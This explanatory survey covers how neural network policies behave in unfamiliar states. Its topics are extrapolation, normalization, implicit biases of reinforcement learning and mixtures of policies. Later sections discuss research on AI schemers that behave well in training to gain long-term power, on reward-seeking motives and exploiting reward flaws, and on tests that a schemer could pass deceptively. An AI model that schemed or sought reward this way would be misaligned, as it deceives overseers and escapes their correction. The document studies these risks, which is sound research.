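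If the training distribution covers every direction from the origin, the network converges to the linear target as the number of randomly drawn examples grows. In experiments, extrapolation errors were small under this condition and much larger when some input dimensions were constant or always positive. Xu and colleagues suggest that spurious correlations do harm for the same reason. If every camel in a set of photographs stands in a desert, for example, the set lacks some combinations of features. An agent's own habits can leave similar gaps, as in the maze where its location always matched the signal.

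*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra et al., 2026) proposes a more general criterion for extrapolation. The network must be able to represent the target exactly, and the data must determine which of the representable functions is the target. A ReLU network can represent |x|, and it extrapolates it almost perfectly if the training range includes the corner at zero. It can also represent a sawtooth with 50 teeth, but after training on three of them it does not produce the other 47.

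A wrong continuation may be just as predictable as a right one, so a forecaster doesn't need the network to extend the function correctly. The three-unit network doesn't follow x², but anyone who measures its slope just below 3 and knows that no unit switches at larger inputs can calculate its output at 10.

### Other units and normalization

Rocha and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 units to fit x² between −3 and 3, using different activation functions. Sigmoid units level off on both sides, and the network's output did too, near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The output kept growing on both sides when the units were GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers, the architecture behind language models. A single GELU unit grows on one side and approaches zero on the other, but fitting a symmetric curve usually takes some units that grow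 to the left and others that grow to the right. At inputs of 200 and −200, where x² is 40,000, the network's outputs were about 1,100 and 1,180.

Of 15 GELU networks with widths from 4 to 128, 14 had outputs that grew in both directions. In the other, all units faced the same way, so the output flattened on the left, as in the three-unit example. These networks are tiny and have a single input. Transformers also contain *layer normalization*, which rescales the values within a layer to have a mean of zero and a fixed spread, and this changes how they extrapolate.

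Ziomek and colleagues prove that one normalization layer anywhere in an infinitely wide, fully connected network is enough to keep its expected output within a finite bound for every input. Without normalization, some training sets make the output grow without limit. In small one-dimensional tests, ordinary ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the outputs of normalized networks quickly leveled off. In a test on proteins larger than any in the training data, R² was 0.50 with normalization and 0.31 without, although the two kinds of network performed about equally well on proteins of sizes seen in training.

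The guarantee depends on training as well as architecture. Ziomek and colleagues show that, even with layer normalization, some weight settings minimize the training loss but still produce unlimited outputs. In the infinite-width limit, gradient descent from random weights avoids these settings, so its implicit bias makes behavior far from the data more predictable.

### From outputs to actions

Many policies pass the network's final values through another function before acting. In continuous control this is often tanh, which maps each value to between −1 and 1. Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Arithmetic Actor Heads and Training Stabilization for Out-of-Distribution Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a linear output layer does not make the whole policy linear. If the value before the tanh keeps growing along a ray, the action approaches one of its limits, such as full throttle. With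 a softmax over separate actions, if one action's value grows faster than the others, its probability approaches 100%.

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyzes a case where extrapolation matters for high-stakes decisions, using a model of an agent that chooses between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. One policy it studies gives each objective a fixed weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability with a logistic function, the two-option version of the softmax. If the task's weight is positive, the probability of choosing the task over the rule approaches 100% as the task's value increases, even in situations where people never reward that choice.

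Suppose the sum is the task's value minus 5. At values of 1 and 2, the agent picks the task over the rule about 2% and 5% of the time, so a test in that range would look fairly reassuring. At a value of 10, it does so 99% of the time. Someone who knows that the policy has this form could easily predict the change from the low-stakes data, but for a neural network, the form is itself uncertain.

The output layer may matter less than these examples suggest. Zhang and colleagues trained policies to decide how long buses should wait at stops, then tested them with up to 50 times the normal passenger flow. Changes that stabilized training accounted for most of the improvement over earlier methods, and no type of output layer was best under all conditions.

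### Drift toward a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) find in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that a network's outputs tend to approach a constant as its inputs become less like the training data. This constant is the single output that would minimize the average training loss if the network had to give the same output for every input. For squared error it is the average label, and for a classifier it is the share of each class in the training data.

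They tested this with convolutional networks and a transformer on eight datasets, including product reviews and photographs of objects, faces and skin lesions. The unfamiliar inputs included blurred faces, sketches of objects the network had seen only in photographs, and skin images from another country. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a simple classifier to tell the new data from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the network's outputs generally were to the constant. Some networks also output an uncertainty estimate, which rose on unfamiliar inputs, so the outputs were not all shrinking toward zero.

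Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the inner layers. On familiar inputs, a layer's features line up well with the few directions that the next layer's weights amplify. Features from unfamiliar inputs line up less well, so the signal weakens as it passes through the later layers. Once little signal is left, the output comes mostly from the bias terms, which are the same for every input. When the researchers set the signal entering the last layers to zero, the output was close to the best constant.

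Kang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified deep ReLU network, that features must lie in a very narrow set of directions to produce a large output. The evidence that unfamiliar inputs miss those directions comes from the measurements rather than the proof, and there are exceptions. When they altered images of digits to fool the network, the features grew stronger and the outputs moved away from the constant. In a network that estimated age from faces, blurring the images moved the estimates toward the constant, but adding speckled noise raised them. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. This would have been hard to predict without knowing which features the network used.

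The trend also appears in averages over whole datasets, so individual inputs may not follow it. For the product reviews, the unfamiliar set contained only reviews the model had misclassified. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this choice may itself have moved the average closer to the constant. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet say exactly when the drift occurs or how far it goes.

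### Which pattern to expect

Despite seeming to conflict, the two findings can both be true of ReLU networks trained on squared error, partly because they concern different kinds of change to the input. Xu and colleagues make the input larger in a fixed direction, while blurring or redrawing a picture changes its content without making its pixel values much larger. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the input by ten multiplies the output by ten, so an unfamiliar sketch could produce a weak signal that becomes ten times as strong when the sketch is made ten times as bright.

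Ziomek and colleagues note that in very high dimensions, most pairs of inputs are nearly perpendicular, and the kernel of a ReLU network is roughly constant unless the inputs are very large. The network's predictions are then nearly flat over a large region outside the data. Their theorem about unlimited growth also assumes that the training inputs point in similar directions, which is unlikely in such spaces.

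Rocha and colleagues add normalization and the type of output to the explanation. Normalization limits growth as inputs get larger, but it isn't necessary for the drift toward a constant. Kang and colleagues found similar weakening of the features in networks with layer normalization, with batch normalization and with neither. A softmax output keeps every probability between 0 and 1, but it doesn't make the probabilities return to the training average. Earlier work that Rocha and colleagues cite shows that ReLU classifiers can become arbitrarily confident far from the data.

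Knowing whether a new state is larger than the familiar ones or different in kind therefore helps to forecast the policy's behavior. For a larger input, such as a position twice as far from the target, a straight-line continuation is a reasonable first guess if the network has no normalization. A weaker signal is more likely when the input is different in kind, such as a camera image of an unfamiliar room. Many real situations probably differ in both ways.

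Kang and colleagues did not test policy gradient, and a policy that reverted to the best constant action would not necessarily be safe. In the corridor example, the best action for a robot that cannot see its position is "east". If its network reverted to "east" on the ledge, the robot would push against the wall forever.

### Choosing the fallback

Designers can use this drift by choosing rewards so that the constant prediction favors a cautious action. Kang and colleagues tested this with an agent that earns 1 point for classifying an image correctly, loses 4 for a mistake, and gets 0 for abstaining. Its network predicts the reward for each option, and the agent chooses the option with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one class is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so the best constant prediction favors abstaining. The agent abstained more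 often as the images became noisier. A standard classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training data.

Another option is to build part of the solution into the architecture. Xu and colleagues studied networks that compute shortest paths on a graph. If the architecture takes the minimum over neighboring nodes, the rest of the network only has to learn a linear function, the sum of a distance and an edge length. Such networks extrapolated to unfamiliar graphs much better than networks that summed over the neighbors. But the designer has to know enough about the task to build in the minimum.

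*XQCfD* (Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy design that Watson and colleagues proposed earlier, which should make actions nearly random in unfamiliar states. The simulated robots first imitate expert demonstrations, then improve by reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the imitation policy. With an ordinary network, the imitation policy may concentrate on an arbitrary action in states the demonstrations did not cover, and the penalty would then keep the robot close to that action. If the imitation policy is close to uniform in those states, the robot is free to explore.

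For each component of the action, the policy draws a number z from a normal distribution and outputs tanh(z):

mean of z = μᵀφ(s), variance of z = φ(s)ᵀΣφ(s)

Here φ(s) is a list of features of the state s, and training adjusts μ and Σ. The features are *stationary*, meaning that φ(s)ᵀφ(s′) depends only on the distance between s and s′, so φ(s)ᵀφ(s) is the same in every state. If μ starts at zero and Σ at a multiple of the identity matrix, the untrained policy has the same action distribution in every state, and with a suitable variance the tanh makes that distribution roughly uniform. For typical choices of features, φ(s)ᵀφ(s′) approaches zero as the states get farther apart, so the features of a state far from the demonstrations are almost perpendicular to those of the demonstrated states, and training barely changes the policy there. The linear controller did nothing in unvisited directions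 for much the same reason, but here the designer deliberately chose the starting behavior.

The property is exact only with infinitely many features, so Palenicek and colleagues approximate it with a finite set of random periodic functions. They apply these functions to the output of an ordinary network rather than to the raw state. If that network maps an unfamiliar state close to a familiar one, the policy will presumably act as it does in the familiar one. The design had clear benefits over a standard network in 6 of 11 manipulation tasks, but those comparisons measured task success, not how uniform the actions were in unfamiliar states. Even when the design works as intended, it makes the distribution of actions predictable, and a random action from that distribution can still be dangerous.

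### When the output changes the next input

A misjudged age does not affect the next photograph, but a policy's action helps determine the next state. Zhang and colleagues derive a bound for a single action. If d is the displacement from a training state, a smooth policy differs from a reference controller by at most

δ + ε‖d‖ + (L/2)‖d‖²

where δ limits the error at the training state, ε the error in the slope there, and L how fast the slope error can grow. The bound does not cover what happens when the next action starts from the state that this error produced.

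A system with one number as its state is enough to show the difference. Let x′ = 2x + u, so that without control the state doubles at every step. Suppose training covered states between −1 and 1, and the network learned u = −1.2x there, which shrinks the state by 20% per step. Outside that range, it continues in a straight line with slope −s, so for x above 1

u = −1.2 − s(x − 1)

and likewise, with the signs reversed, below −1. The table shows what happens from x = 4 for four values of s. All four controllers are identical on the training range.

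| Step | s = 1.2 | s = 0.95 | s = 0.90 | s = 0 (flat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 3.37 | 5.59 | 2,868 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 2.35 | 9.73 | 2.9 million |
| 30 | 0.005 | 0.71 | 20.4 | 3.0 billion |

At x = 4, the controllers with s = 0.95 and s = 0.90 output −4.05 and −3.90, a difference of about 4%. Yet one brings the state back and the other loses it. When s is below 1, there is a threshold at

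x = (1.2 − s) / (1 − s)

The state returns if it starts below this threshold and diverges if it starts above it. The threshold is 5 for s = 0.95 and 3 for s = 0.90. The starting state lies between the two, so it returns in the first case and diverges in the second, although these networks would score almost equally well on average output error.

A bounded output is a disadvantage in this system, although it would protect a robot arm from extreme voltages. If the action can never exceed size M, the state grows at every step once it is above M, whatever the controller does. If the output returned to the best constant, the result would be worse still. When the training states are symmetric around zero, the average action is zero, so the state doubles at every step.

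An outer slope that is too large does much less harm than one that is too small. Any s between 1 and 3 brings the state back from any distance, so the controller still works if its outer slope is twice the correct one, but can fail if the slope is 25% too small. If the system were x′ = 0.5x + u instead, the state would shrink without any control, and even the flat continuation would bring it back. How accurately a forecaster has to know the network's extrapolation therefore depends on the system the network controls.

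## Which policy is selected when several score equally well

When several policies score equally well in training, as the controllers with different outer slopes did, a forecaster has to know which one training will produce. That depends partly on whether training starts from a randomly initialized network or from a model that already has learned behaviors.

### Training from scratch

Suppose a robot must cross an empty square room from the southwest corner to the northeast corner. Following the walls is optimal, and so is choosing at random between north and east whenever both lead closer. The random policy has higher *entropy*, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probabilities across actions. Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021), in *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, prove that a simple training method tends to produce such policies, even though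 its objective does not reward randomness.

Their method has two parts. The *critic* estimates Q(s,a), the return to expect after action a in state s, by watching the current policy act. The *actor* is the policy itself. It computes a score for each action as a linear function of the state's features, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. All scores start at zero. After each round, the actor adds the critic's estimates Q̂, multiplied by a small step size θ, to its scores. This gives

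ln [π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = θ · Σ [Q̂(s,a) − Q̂(s,b)]

where the sum covers all rounds so far. If the critic rated two actions equally in every round, they are still equally likely at the end. But two actions that are equally good for a finished policy may have been unequal for a clumsy one. If one of two short routes passes a hole, a robot that still moves at random does better on the other, and that route keeps its head start.

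The theorem limits how large a head start can become. Let π̄ be the optimal policy with the highest entropy, which chooses evenly among the best actions in every state. With suitable step sizes, and with a probability that approaches one as the number of rounds grows, every policy along the way satisfies

KL(π̄ ‖ π) ≤ ln k + 1/(1 − γ)²

Here k is the number of actions, KL(p ‖ q) is the sum of p ln(p/q) over all actions, and the left side is an average over the states that π̄ visits. If π gave one of the best actions zero probability, the left side would be infinite, so π must give each of them some probability.

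However, the limit is very loose. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, it is about 101, which would allow the probability of one of two equally good actions to fall to about 10⁻⁸⁸. Hu and colleagues describe the bias as weak, in the sense that training stays within some distance of the high-entropy policy but need not reach it.

The theorem also assumes that some optimal policy can get from any state to any other, so it does not cover states like the ledge. The algorithm does determine the policy's behavior in one case, when a state's features are perpendicular to those of all visited states. Training then leaves the state's scores at zero, as it did the linear controller's output, and the policy acts uniformly at random there. A high-entropy policy also tends to visit more of the room than one that follows the walls, so it leaves fewer states unvisited.

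In *The RL Perceptron*, Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023) study a problem in which almost every state is new and only one policy is correct. An agent makes T left-or-right choices per episode, each based on the sign of a weighted sum of D fresh random numbers. A hidden "teacher" with its own fixed weights defines the correct choices, and the agent may get its reward only at the end, if all T choices were correct. When D is large, the length of the agent's weight vector and its overlap with the teacher's are enough to describe the progress of training. Patel and colleagues derive equations for both quantities, and the equations closely matched a simulation with D = 900 and T = 12.

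In this model, we can forecast success in unvisited states from the training recipe. If the numbers follow a normal distribution and the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors is ρ, the agent chooses correctly with probability 1 − arccos(ρ)/π. For ρ = 0.95, the agent has a 90% chance of making a single choice correctly and a 28% chance of making all 12 choices in an episode correctly.

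The rewards influence which policy training reaches. Penalties for failed episodes can trap the agent at a suboptimal policy, and a stricter condition for earning the reward makes learning slower but more accurate. Patel and colleagues found a similar trade-off between speed and accuracy in two video games. But the new states in their model come from the same distribution as the old ones, and the agent's choices don't affect what it observes next. The training data also cover every direction, so the rewards fully determine which policy is best.

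### Training from a pretrained model

When reinforcement learning begins, a language model already assigns a probability to every response in every state. Unlike the lookup table's arbitrary starting values on the ledge, these probabilities encode most of what the model learned from text. It is therefore natural to predict that the model will behave as before in states that the new training does not visit.

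Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that among all policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original model in KL divergence. For a single decision, this gives a reason to expect the high-entropy bias and extends it to starting policies that aren't uniform. If the untrained policy is uniform over k actions, another policy's KL divergence from it is ln k minus that policy's entropy, so the optimal policy with the highest entropy is also the closest to the untrained one.

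Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 55% of the time, gives a correct answer X 30% of the time, and gives another correct answer Y 15% of the time. If we sample answers and discard the wrong ones, X makes up 67% of the rest and Y 33%. This distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the original of any that excludes wrong answers, −ln 0.45 or about 0.80. Always answering Y would be just as correct, but its KL divergence is 1.90.

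If the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the basic policy gradient pushes the model toward this filtered distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeated filtering and refitting converges to the closest correct policy the model can represent. The proof covers single decisions, requires each refit to be almost exact, and assumes that the representable policies form an exponential family. Neural network policies generally don't, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge.

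*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) instead trains the model to reproduce answers from a fixed data set. If someone else wrote those answers, they may all be Y, and training then changes the model more than the task requires.

To compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on math, chemistry questions or software tool use. The reinforcement learning runs had no penalty for drifting from the original model. As the models trained this way improved on the new task, their scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. The SFT models made similar gains but lost much more on those benchmarks, especially after training on math.

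The researchers repeated the comparison in simulation with OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot arm. The new skill was picking up a can from positions on a 10-by-10 grid, and the old skill was opening and closing drawers. Reinforcement learning again preserved the old skill better, though the paper only plots this result and gives no numbers in the text.

To find a measurement that would predict the losses, they also took a small network that had learned to classify digits and clothing and trained it on a new task. It was shown a digit and could name any digit of the same parity, so many policies were correct. The KL divergence between the old and new policies on digit images explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. For the language models, KL divergence on the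 new task explained 71%. These predictions use KL(π₀ ‖ π), where π₀ is the original model and π is the new policy, whereas the theorem concerns minimizing KL(π ‖ π₀). The two can differ greatly when the new policy has dropped something the old one often did.

These results are encouraging for forecasting, because a measurement in visited states predicted an average change in unvisited ones. But the connection is only empirical, since a network can in principle answer every math question as before and every other question differently. Closeness on the new task therefore does not limit how much the network's answers change on other tasks. Averages over benchmarks can also hide large changes in rare situations. Studies of *spillover*, in which training one behavioral trait changes another, examine these side effects one trait at a time.

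### Closeness or fresh data?

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same advantage for reinforcement learning but doubt that KL divergence fully explains it. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points. A loss is the average drop on tasks outside the training set, so a negative loss is an improvement.

| New task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | RL: gain | RL: loss elsewhere |
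|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Chen and colleagues' reinforcement learning normally includes a penalty for drifting from the original model. Removing it made little difference, except when Llama models trained on following instructions. A basic policy gradient method without the usual scaling of rewards learned less but also forgot little. They conclude that the protection against forgetting comes mainly from *on-policy data*, meaning answers the current version of the model has just produced. Shenfeld and colleagues agree that on-policy data matter, and found that also learning from mistakes made little difference.

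The two papers disagree about whether KL divergence is the underlying cause of forgetting. Across Chen and colleagues' models, methods and tasks, its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52. They also fine-tuned a model on its own correct answers, all sampled before training began. By the theory above, these answers come from the closest correct distribution. Yet a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on general knowledge lost 34.6 points on other tasks and ended at a KL divergence of 39. With reinforcement learning, it lost 0.3 points and ended at a KL divergence of 4. With at most five sampled answers per question, fine-tuning evidently did not bring the network to the distribution the answers came from. In tests with Qwen models, sampling new answers at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of the forgetting.

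Chen and colleagues illustrate their explanation with bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. If the model consists of a single curve, that curve has to move away from the old knowledge to reach the new task, and reinforcement learning causes slightly more forgetting than SFT. If the model already consists of two curves, reinforcement learning can move one and leave the other in place. This advantage over SFT shrinks when the new task is far from anything the model does at the start. The prediction that a model will behave as before is therefore safer after training that refines existing behavior than after training that demands something very different.

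### Mixtures of policies

Even if training leaves every existing behavior intact, it can change which one appears. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) describe a model as a weighted mixture:

π(y|x) = w₁π₁(y|x) + w₂π₂(y|x) + …

For each prompt x, the model in effect draws one of the component policies, with probabilities given by the weights, and responds as that policy would. The components are *conditional* policies because each may behave differently on different kinds of prompt. Suppose that training leaves the components alone and adjusts only the weights, which are a softmax of scores η. If rᵢ is component i's average reward on the training prompts and r̄ the average for the whole mixture, continuous gradient ascent changes the scores at the rate

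dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the weight of every component with less than the maximum reward goes to zero, which they call concentration. They also prove that among components tied for the maximum, the ratio of a larger weight to a smaller one keeps growing, which they call amplification. This happens because the bracket in the equation is the same for tied components, so the one with the larger weight gains weight faster.

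Amplification conflicts with the picture of a closest solution. If we treat the answers X and Y from the earlier example as components, the different update rules lead to different results:

| Update rule | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 15% |
| Filter and refit exactly (Shenfeld and colleagues) | 67% | 33% |
| Add each answer's value to its score (Hu and colleagues) | 67% | 33% |
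| Plain gradient ascent on the scores, at 99% accuracy | 90% | 9% |

With further training, plain gradient ascent moves X toward 100%. Predicting which of two equally good answers will dominate therefore requires knowing the update rule as well as the original model. In all three cases, though, the answer that was more common at the start stays more common.

To test the idea on a real network, Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to behave as a mixture of two invented characters, Alice and Bob. The training prompts were 375 multiple-choice science questions, preceded by either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. Each response begins with the character's name, and after fine-tuning the model chose each name about half the time.

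The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. The model came to respond as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to 0 under label B. The questions were identical under both labels, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. Training on label B instead produced the opposite pattern.

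Accuracy under label A did not double when Alice's share did. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute this to measuring accuracy by always taking the model's most likely output, which exaggerates small imbalances in the mixture. In preliminary runs with random sampling, accuracy did double, from 0.30 to 0.60.

RL's Razor would not have predicted the failure under label B. Under label A, the correct policy closest to the original mixture is all Alice, with a KL(π ‖ π₀) of about ln 2, or 0.69. Moving from half Alice to all Alice gives the same KL under label B, but there it eliminates every correct answer.

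Knowing how often the model answers under each label would not be enough to predict the result either. Without the names, the original mixture answers about half the questions and refuses the other half under both labels. A mixture of one character who always answers and one who always refuses would have the same rates, but training it on label A would select the character who always answers and improve accuracy under label B. The forecaster has to know which behaviors belong to the same character, and could learn this from the names only because the researchers had planted them.

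The effect also appeared in three other models, including one with 27 billion parameters. It persisted when the two kinds of prompt came from different question sets instead of carrying labels, and was slightly weaker when the characters differed in whether they reasoned in English or Chinese instead of in their names. A larger version had six labels and 20 characters, each of whom answered under a different set of three labels. Training on labels A, D and F selected the only character who answered under all three, and accuracy under the other labels fell to zero.

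Another version labeled the questions by year, from 2024 to 2027. Three characters answered questions up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. They supplied 80%, 15% and 5% of the fine-tuning examples. The 2025 and 2026 characters both answer every 2025 question, so they tie when training uses those questions. After this training, the 2025 character's share was 81%, so its ratio to the 2026 character was at least 4 to 1, up from 3 to 1 in the examples, which fits amplification. Training on 2026 questions then raised the 2026 character's share to 96%. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout, because selection cannot produce a behavior that no component has.

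Barzdukas and colleagues built these mixtures themselves, so their experiments show that such failures can happen but not how often they happen in ordinary training. The researchers present the experiments as existence proofs and note that it was hard to make the setup more natural in several ways at once.

### From policies to motives

Nobody has a list of the components of an advanced agent. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, apply similar reasoning in words. They predict which *cognitive patterns*, or computations inside an AI that influence its actions, will have influence after training, based on fitness and an implicit prior. Fitness is how far the behavior a pattern produces leads training to strengthen that pattern. The prior covers everything else that makes a pattern more or less likely. Barzdukas and colleagues describe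 their own mechanism as a special case of this model, with the initial weights as the prior and the rewards as fitness.

A *motivation* in this model is a pattern that favors whatever actions it predicts will lead to some outcome. Mallen and Shlegeris use the word only to describe how an AI's actions depend on its situation, without assuming any separate part inside the AI that holds its goals. They identify three kinds of motivation that would earn the maximum reward in a simplified training process:

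| Kind of AI | Why it scores well in training | What to expect in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | It wants reward, or influence over the deployed AI's behavior | It probably keeps following local incentives |
| Schemer | It wants something long-term and needs to be deployed to get it | It tries to gain lasting power |
| Kludge | It has many narrow drives that together fit the training tasks | It depends on the drives, and may resemble training |

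The follow-up post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) points out that all three would behave the same way during training. The rewards cannot separate them, so a forecast has to rely on the prior, and Mallen and Shlegeris list considerations about the prior that favor different motivations. A single general motivation might take fewer parameters to represent than many narrow ones, which favors fitness-seekers and schemers. Narrow drives need less computation than reasoning about long-term consequences, which favors kludges. A schemer that only ever has to pursue reward might gradually turn into a reward-seeker, because its other tendencies go unused. Developers can also make their intended motivation more salient. The model has no way to weigh these considerations against each other, so it does not give probabilities for the possibilities it lists.

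Fitness is also less decisive in practice than in the simplified process. Mallen and Shlegeris note that many current models probably finish training without exploiting some flaws in their rewards, because they never tried the behavior that would have exploited them. They therefore expect the pretrained model's habits to persist, though less so as reinforcement learning becomes more intensive.

Developers also test models and change the training if they dislike the results. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an "honest test", in which developers credibly offer the AI a high reward for doing something harmful. An AI that seeks reward would accept, even if developers then corrected it, but one that seeks influence over the deployed AI's behavior would decline. The test thus creates a state in which policies that scored equally well behave differently. But it may also favor schemers, since they have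 a reason to pass it.

The model works less well if training is strongly path-dependent. An AI that gets caught cheating a few times early on may never cheat again, and so never discover a subtler method that would have been rewarded. A more serious limitation, described in the follow-up post, is that the original model leaves out the effect of an AI's own reflection on its motivations. The post says this reflection might be the dominant cause of those motivations. It also predicts that motivations will keep changing during deployment, once AIs have better memory and communicate more with each other.

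### Counting possible goals

One proposed source for the prior is the number of possible goals. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* describes an argument of this kind. An AI that is not a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still behave well in training. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, so we should expect training to produce one, other things being equal. Carlsmith prefers the more cautious claim that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer and that the possibility deserves substantial weight.

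Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. The number of input-output tables that fit those problems has about 430 million digits, and almost all of these tables are wrong on nearly every other problem.

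Networks that fail to generalize can lie close to ones that generalize well. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out data. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but did little better than chance on new examples, while networks trained in the ordinary way reached 98.5% accuracy. Ordinary training did not produce the bad solutions, just as it did not produce the failing pendulum controller that Razin and colleagues trained deliberately.

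The probability that training produces a policy from some class is the number of policies in the class multiplied by the average probability of producing each one. If there were a million times as many schemers as non-schemers, but training were a billion times less likely to produce a particular schemer than a particular non-schemer, a schemer would still be a thousand times less likely overall. Counting policies is enough only if training is equally likely to produce each of them, and the example of addition shows that it is not.

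Counting arguments also leave it unclear what to count. The post *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, in which the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle depends on the procedure for choosing the chord. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a random radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random within the disk. For AI, the procedure is training, and counting goals, sets of weights or patterns of behavior can give different results. Belrose and Pope add that goals may be only a way of summarizing behavior, which would make them a poor thing to count.

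But this reply does not show that schemers are unlikely. The addition network faces new problems of the same kind it was trained on, and a schemer would also behave well on familiar kinds of problems but differently elsewhere. Belrose and Pope cite evidence that performance often carries over to data that look fairly different, but in the corridor both "go east" and "shortest way to the dock" generalize perfectly until the robot starts on the ledge. Engineers also learned to avoid overfitting from decades of failed tests, whereas a competent schemer would pass the tests that might have taught them to avoid scheming.

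Arguments from simplicity face a similar problem. Training might find a schemer more easily because a schemer can have a very simple goal. Belrose and Pope object that "simple" has no fixed meaning apart from the biases of network training, and that those biases seem to make scheming less likely. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes, while a schemer has to change its behavior sharply in response to subtle cues. The Alice experiment weakens this objection somewhat, since a small network learned to switch from answering to refusing when one letter changed. But it learned the switch from explicit examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether training would produce such a switch without them.

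In the discussion below *counting arguments in ai safety*, a commenter argues that friendly goals would be rare under almost any reasonable way of counting. The post's author replies that very few of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet it was apparently not hard for natural selection to favor legs. The author still accepts counting as some evidence, but gives it less weight the further the count is from how training works. For small agents, one can measure how likely training is to produce each outcome by training many agents and recording what each one learns. Brown and Young's method of *latent policy gradients* uses such records to make numerical forecasts.

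## Experiments on new starts and unfamiliar trajectories

A direct way to study behavior in new states is to train agents, put them into unfamiliar states of the same task, and record what they do. Such experiments often let researchers predict where a policy will fail, but seldom which action it will take there.

### Memorized levels and altered starts

In 2018, several groups found that agents with high scores could fail after small changes to their starting state. Witty and colleagues used the Atari game Amidar, in which the player earns points by covering the line segments of a grid while avoiding five enemies. Their agent had always started from the same position. In one test, they filled in a single segment before play began, which left the player slightly less to do, and the agent's reward fell to about a tenth of its previous level.

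*A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ballas and Pineau, 2018) limited the number of starting states during training. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) summarizes its finding that agents trained on fewer than five starting states had trouble avoiding failure from others in the same set.

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues measured how many levels of a game an agent must train on to do well on new ones. In their game, CoinRun, a character runs past obstacles to a coin at the far right. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on new levels from the same generator. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and a gap was still noticeable with 16,000. Agents did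 best when every training episode used a new level, about 2 million in all.

When the training set had only 500 levels, adding randomness to the agent's actions improved performance on new levels more than standard remedies such as penalizing large weights did. But Cobbe and colleagues cite a study in which random starting positions often failed to stop agents from memorizing individual generated mazes.

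### The key and the door

A performance gap between familiar and new states shows that the agent relies on something specific to its training, but doesn't identify what. One possible explanation is policy confounding, which Suau and colleagues illustrate with a corridor called Key2Door and the maze with colored signals. *Breaking Habits* calculates the numbers for a version of the corridor.

The corridor has cells numbered 0 to 6, with a key near the left end and a door at the right end. The agent observes which cell it is in and whether it has the key. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the door with the key and 0 for reaching it without the key, and it loses 0.01 per step. Every training episode begins in cell 2, so the best policy is to go left for the key and then right to the door.

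An agent that moves at random has the key on 83% of its visits to cell 6, which is next to the door. When it takes the best action 70% of the time, the share rises to 98%, and at 90% it is about 99.9%. By then the cell number almost perfectly predicts whether the agent has the key. A network that ignores the key from cell 3 onward therefore does almost as well in training as one that uses it, and further training on the same route does nothing to preserve the distinction. If an experimenter then places the agent in cell 6 without the key, it moves right to the door.

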